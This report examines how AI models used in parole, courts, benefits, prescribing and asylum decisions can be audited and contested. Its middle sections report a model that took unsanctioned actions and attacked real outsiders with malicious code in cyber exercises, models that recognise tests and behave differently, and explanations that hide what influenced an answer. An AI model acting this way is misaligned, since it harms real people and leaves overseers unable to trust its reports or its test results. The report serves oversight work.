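Another limit of testing with altered cases is that it shows only whether the changed detail affects the model's recommendation. A model that recommended jail for everybody would pass every test that changed only the defendant's name. A model that treated an address in a poor neighbourhood as a sign of danger could pass the same tests.

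### Answers that vary, and models that change

A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a formula gives the same person the same score every time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models by repeatedly asking them which side should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases. Even at the setting that makes answers as consistent as possible, the most stable model contradicted itself on about a tenth of the questions, and the least stable on about half. The questions were hard, so routine cases would probably produce less variation.

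If a model recommends detention in 30% of runs on the same file, a defendant's liberty depends partly on which run the court gets. An agency could run the file five times and take the majority answer, but that would still recommend detention 16% of the time. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) objects that evaluations often ignore both this variation and the size of the errors. A model that is always a month too harsh can have the same average error as one that is occasionally ten years too harsh.

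Auditors can also easily miss rare behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran the exercise once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times would still have about a 10% chance.

An explicit prohibition can affect a model's behavior more than the facts that make an action wrong. In replays of the most serious attack, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 carried forward from its earlier work. With sixteen additions indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, the model still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A benefits office should therefore not assume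 that a model will respond properly to evidence of hardship just because the evidence is in the file.

A test result also no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. Researchers at AISI measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 100 simulated scenarios. The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, but rose from 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These results show that a new version can behave very differently from the last one, although they measure attacks rather than bad advice.

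Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), so at least one government test came only after release. The delay is longer for outcome studies. If researchers follow defendants for two years, as they did in Broward County, their results will probably describe a model that nobody uses any more. Altered-case tests take hours and can be repeated for every update. Running a new version on old files with known outcomes is also quick, but the model may have seen those outcomes in training.

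### When a model recognises the test

COMPAS could not tell a validation study from a real arrest. A language model sometimes can, and may behave differently as a result.

Järviniemi and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they recognized their surroundings as simulated or suspected that someone was testing their conduct. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will then overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. If a model instead suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

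Mythos 5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, mentioned it far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. However, the institute itself claims only that its data cannot separate the two explanations.

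Questioning a model directly is no substitute for testing its behavior. In the replays, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. An agency that asks a model whether it would take race into account therefore learns little about what the model will do with a real file. Whether the reasons a model writes for a decision are its real ones is a separate problem.

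This evidence all comes from hacking exercises, and the researchers do not claim that it extends to other work. But a model could easily recognise a batch of identical résumés with different names as a test. This might partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found more bias after adding realistic details, although the details themselves, especially the strict limit on acceptances, could also be the cause. Auditors can reduce the problem by mixing altered files into an agency's ordinary workload and comparing the results with logs of real decisions.

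### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Another approach is to start with close supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatment from a questionnaire and face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

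To show what each stage could detect, suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in 200, each patient gets one prescription, and physicians recognise every mistake they see.

| Stage | Physicians' role | Chance that they see at least one such mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 39% |
| Next 400 | One reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | 87% |
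| Each 1,000 after that | One reviews a 10% sample | 39% |

The first stage is good at exposing frequent errors. If physicians would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. But the physicians see the AI's answer before giving their own, which may bias them towards it. Asking them to prescribe first would be a better test. The adverse event rule reveals little about the AI at this stage, because the physicians should stop its dangerous prescriptions before anyone uses them.

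The AI could also pass the review despite problems confined to a small group. If 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the AI gets 20% of their prescriptions wrong, it makes about two errors, which alone would leave overall agreement at 98%. Checking prescriptions also wouldn't reveal people the AI wrongly turned away, unless someone reviewed the refusals too.

The second stage is the first real test of whether the AI causes harm, because patients receive its prescriptions directly. A patient could use the wrong medicine for up to a week before a physician reviewed the case. Even if none of the 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for mild acne creams but would be alarming for stronger drugs.

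In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ABC News describes the sampling as monthly and Becker's Hospital Review as weekly. Sampling at either interval could reveal a gradual decline or the effects of a new model version, but nine in ten unreported mistakes would go unreviewed. Returning to the first stage after each major model change would protect better than continued sampling.

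An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking by class prevents good results for one kind of drug from hiding bad results for another. The state's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, refused to suspend the pilot and said it was operating safely. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the office had received two monthly reports after about three months, both from the company.

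### Who would carry out audits

Utah is adding outside evaluators to its medical pilots, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the company give patient data to auditors vetted by the state if it removes identifying details. This protects patients, but face scans are hard to anonymise, so auditors may not get the ones the AI used.

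Utah officials have also drafted a law that would define "meaningful review" of medical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed professional would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot would meet that definition. A similar rule for courts could at least prohibit checking only a sample of recommendations and describing every decision as made by a human.

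McClory-Tiarks and colleagues find that audit mechanisms in British probation are underdeveloped. They propose a published checklist, adapted from one for the police, that officials would have to complete before adopting an AI tool and keep up to date afterwards. Publishing it would help outsiders notice gaps, but the agency would still be assessing its own purchase. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because it lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including those that assess the risk of offending, certify their own compliance.

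New York City already requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell, because the law leaves employers so much discretion over whether it covers them. The audits compare how often the tool selects people of each race and sex, but do not test whether it selects good workers.

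Other proposals concern the companies that build the models. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in 2026 to promote independent audits of leading developers, with several levels of access and assurance. METR and AISI already do some of this work, but largely by agreement with the developers, who can decline. Their audits could examine how a model was trained and whether it recognizes when it is being tested, which a court or benefits office cannot investigate. An agency that uses the model would still need its own auditor to test it with the agency's files and instructions, and to repeat the test after each update. If the agency or its supplier chooses and pays that auditor, the auditor's incentives resemble those of toolmakers who test their own risk scores.

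## Contesting a decision in which a general-purpose AI model took part

To contest a decision, a person needs evidence about their own case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. Even an independent audit of a model does not give a prisoner this kind of evidence about a parole board's refusal. Suppose an auditor establishes that the model gives the board sound advice in 95% of cases. Of every 1,000 prisoners, 50 still get unsound advice, and none of them can tell from the average that they are among the 50.

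The easiest evidence to get is often the model's own explanation, but a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. A fluent paragraph about a person's record may therefore look like an improvement on the three bars on a chart that COMPAS gave Eric Loomis, yet explain the decision no better.

### What models leave out of their reasons

Researchers test a model's explanations by planting a hint or altering a fact. If the answer changes, they check whether the model mentions the hint or the altered fact. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models 1,708 quiz questions, each with a tentative suggestion from the user, and told the models to end by naming any supplied information they had relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but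 gave that answer in at most one of four attempts without it.

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5 mini named one in 71% of cases, but it credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where it had made no difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the suggestion in 10% of the cases where the suggestion was influential and in 2% of the others. At these rates, a model's failure to mention a fact is almost worthless as evidence that the fact didn't influence it. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that some fact influenced the model. If the same rates apply, that estimate should fall only to 28% if the model doesn't mention the fact, but rise to 68% if it does.

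*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to real case files than quiz questions are. Seven models decided on job, loan and university applications while the researchers changed one detail at a time. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. The 12.4% rate is not typical, however, because the researchers were looking for influences that models left unstated and discarded any factor that a model cited in more than 30% of such responses.

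Whether a model records its use of a fact can also depend on where the fact appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences. All 15 were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the clue came from a retrieved document than when it was in the user's message, and when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. A prison file consists largely of retrieved documents and raw notes, though a prisoner's record may not affect a model in the same way as a user's political leanings.

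Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning tends to be more informative than the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted six kinds of hint in questions for 12 openly available models. A keyword search found mentions of the influential hint in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Using the same questions, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, with rates for individual models from 20% to 95%. Young also cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

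A prisoner's lawyer would want to see the model's hidden reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. The paper recommends that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning text. A court could appoint such an outsider as an expert.

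Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a slightly different case. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that explanations contain real information, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, explained its choice in a dilemma about swerving to avoid pedestrians, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. An explanation is a reasonable place to start looking for an error, but it is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

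A true reason for a decision can still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails both because its assets are over the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A model correctly explained that the assets were too high but didn't mention the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again. In tests of 20 models on denials with several reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason had this fault. The strongest models did much better, and asking for every reason helped most of the weaker ones.

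### Judges' reasons are unreliable too

People who decide cases may also give reasons other than the ones that influenced them. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city released fewer people for several shifts after hearing that police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime. A judge would be unlikely to cite that arrest as a reason to detain someone else. Zhou and colleagues compare models with people on this point, citing social psychology research on how people infer the causes of their own behaviour.

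This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject models simply because their explanations are unreliable, but it does not make a model's explanation better evidence. Appeal courts can tolerate judges' imperfect self-knowledge because they mostly ask whether the stated reasons justify the decision, whatever caused it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. A judge who signs a set of reasons takes responsibility for them as a justification. If a parole board pastes in a model's paragraph, perhaps nobody has considered whether the reasons are good.

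The prisoner does have one advantage in contesting a model's output, because an expert can run the model again on a changed file, which is impossible with a judge.

### A parole refusal, worked through

Suppose a model searches a prisoner's file, summarises it for the parole board and rates his risk of violence as high. The board refuses parole. The summary includes "recent violence in custody", based on an officer's note that the prisoner took part in an assault. A disciplinary hearing later found that he was the victim, but the model's search missed that finding. The model lists his old convictions and an unfinished course as its reasons for the rating, but not the assault.

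If he trusts those reasons, he will finish the course and reapply, and the mistake may count against him again. He needs several kinds of evidence to find out what happened.

| What he needs | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The file as the model received it, including what its search selected | The model worked from a false or incomplete record | Whether the mistake affected the rating |
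| The exact model version, settings and instructions | The agency gave improper instructions, such as treating a claim of innocence as a sign of danger | How the model applied them |
| Repeated runs on the same file | The rating depended partly on luck | Which rating is right |
| Runs with the disputed fact corrected | The mistake raises the rating | Whether the corrected rating is accurate |
| Error rates for similar cases | A high rating means little for people like him | Whether he would reoffend |
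| Evidence of how far officials follow the rating | The rating probably influenced the board | What this board would have done without it |

Suppose the agency hands over the first two items and an expert reruns the model. The expert also corrects a misspelt prison name in one set of runs, to check whether any edit at all changes the result.

| Version of the file | Runs | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
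| Original | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Spelling corrected | 200 | 138 (69%) |
| Result of the hearing added | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The missing result clearly matters, although the model's explanation never mentioned the assault. The reruns also give an estimate of the chance that the omission produced the high rating the board saw. If adding the result never turns a lower rating into a high one, then of every 70 high ratings on the original file, 25 would have occurred anyway and 45 depend on the omission. The chance is therefore 45/70, or 64%, with a margin of error from about 54% to 72%. That would satisfy a court that applies a "more likely than not" standard.

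If the corrected file had instead produced 137 high ratings, the prisoner could no longer reasonably blame the omission for his rating. He could still complain that the board had read a misleading summary.

The original file got a lower rating in 60 of its 200 runs. Whichever rating that file deserves, at least 30% of the runs were wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the same argument about equally good models that disagree about a person, the problem Singh and Castillo studied in Catalan prisons. They list such disagreement as one of three grounds for overturning a decision, along with incorrect facts and relevant evidence that the system did not use. They also prove that common explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions, can only show that a model errs somewhere near a person's case. They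 propose letting people query the model with corrected facts to find out whether it erred in the case itself.

The prisoner's two best arguments are in tension. The first relies on the corrected runs, and an agency that trusts the model enough to use it can hardly dismiss its answer on the right facts. Arguing that the rating was partly luck gives the agency a reason to trust the model less, which makes the 25% figure somewhat less persuasive too. A lawyer might therefore argue the correction first and raise the instability only if needed.

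Further runs of the model could vary facts that should not affect the decision. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did this with court cases and found significant bias in 14 of 15 models, but a bias found across thousands of cases would not prove that it affected the contested decision.

Suppose also the board refuses 90% of prisoners rated high and 60% of those rated medium. Both the board and the model read about these prisoners, so some of this gap would exist without any rating. Even if the rating explains all of it, the prisoner would still have had a 60% chance of refusal with a medium rating. He has therefore shown that the mistake lowered his chance of parole, which supports a new hearing on a corrected file but not immediate release.

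The board may reply, as the judge did in Loomis's case, that it would have made the same decision without the rating. The prisoner could test this if board members had to write down a provisional view before they saw the rating. If they had leaned towards release and then changed their minds, the reply would be hard to believe.

Past error rates would probably help him least. Suppose 30 earlier prisoners of his age got a high rating, and three of the 20 whom the board released later committed violence. That is a rate of 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The figure also leaves out the ten whom the board kept in prison.

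### What agencies record and disclose

The prisoner can run these tests only if the agency kept the right records. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. The agency would have to save the text that the model received, the instructions, the model's version and settings, the output before staff edited it, and when each official read the output. It would also need to keep that version of the model available until the time for appeals had run out, because a version number is little help once the developer has withdrawn the model. If an AI transcription tool wrote some of the notes in the file, the agency should keep the recordings too, because a transcription error may otherwise become the only evidence of what someone said.

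The Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, uses GPT-4o to summarise interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary that the decision-maker reads, and nobody tells them that it exists. Of 203 summaries that the Home Office checked, 45 (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the failures were. It has not published the model's instructions either, and the tool is missing from the government's public register of algorithms.

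The Home Office considers the tool a success. EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* reports that the pilot saved 23 minutes per case and that, according to the department, decisions did not appear to get worse. But SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that staff had to remove nearly one in ten of the pilot's summaries because of flaws. If staff removed them before anyone relied on them, the pilot could not show what happens when a flawed summary reaches a decision-maker.

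Other agencies disclose more. Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children, attaches an AI summary to each new referral, about 1,200 a month. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service described the system in a public transparency record. The service has published no accuracy figure, so a person facing a ban can learn that a model summarised the evidence but not how often its summaries are wrong.

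### Whether appeals correct the errors

A low rate of successful appeals is poor evidence that an agency's decisions are sound, though agencies sometimes cite it as proof, because the rate depends on who appeals. Two agencies that each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, could have different rates if one keeps its AI summaries secret and the other gives them to everyone it refuses.

| | Summaries secret | Summaries disclosed |
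|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 20 | 60 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 40 | 40 |
| Successful appeals by wrongly refused people | 15 | 45 |
| Successful appeals by rightly refused people | 3 | 3 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 48% |
| Share of wrongful refusals corrected | 15% | 45% |

The second agency corrects three times as many of its mistakes, but it looks worse because it loses a higher share of appeals. To measure how well appeals work, an independent reviewer would have to decide a random sample of refusals again, including those that nobody appealed.

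Asylum claimants who do not know about a summary are in the same position as people refused by the first agency. Barristers instructed by a campaign group concluded that the Home Office's tools are probably unlawful, and Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says their opinion opens the way to challenges. The opinion is legal advice, not a ruling, and a claimant would still need to find out that a tool had been used in their case.

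One challenge to a parole board has succeeded. Tasmania's board set conditions barring Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole after a murder conviction, from claiming in the media that she was innocent. *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the board had relied on a document citing nonexistent legal cases, probably invented by an AI model. In September 2026 the state conceded the point, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the conditions invalid.

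Susan Neill-Fraser had lived under the media gag order for most of two years. Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser* reports that the challenge filed in April 2025 argued that the condition was unreasonable and breached freedom of political communication, so the invented cases seem to have come to light only later. They were also unusually easy to expose, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, whereas a misleading summary or an inflated risk rating can't be checked that way.

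The ruling corrected the conditions for one person. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that an independent review will look at any use of unreliable AI-generated material in the board's work. The review could uncover errors in the cases of prisoners who never appealed.
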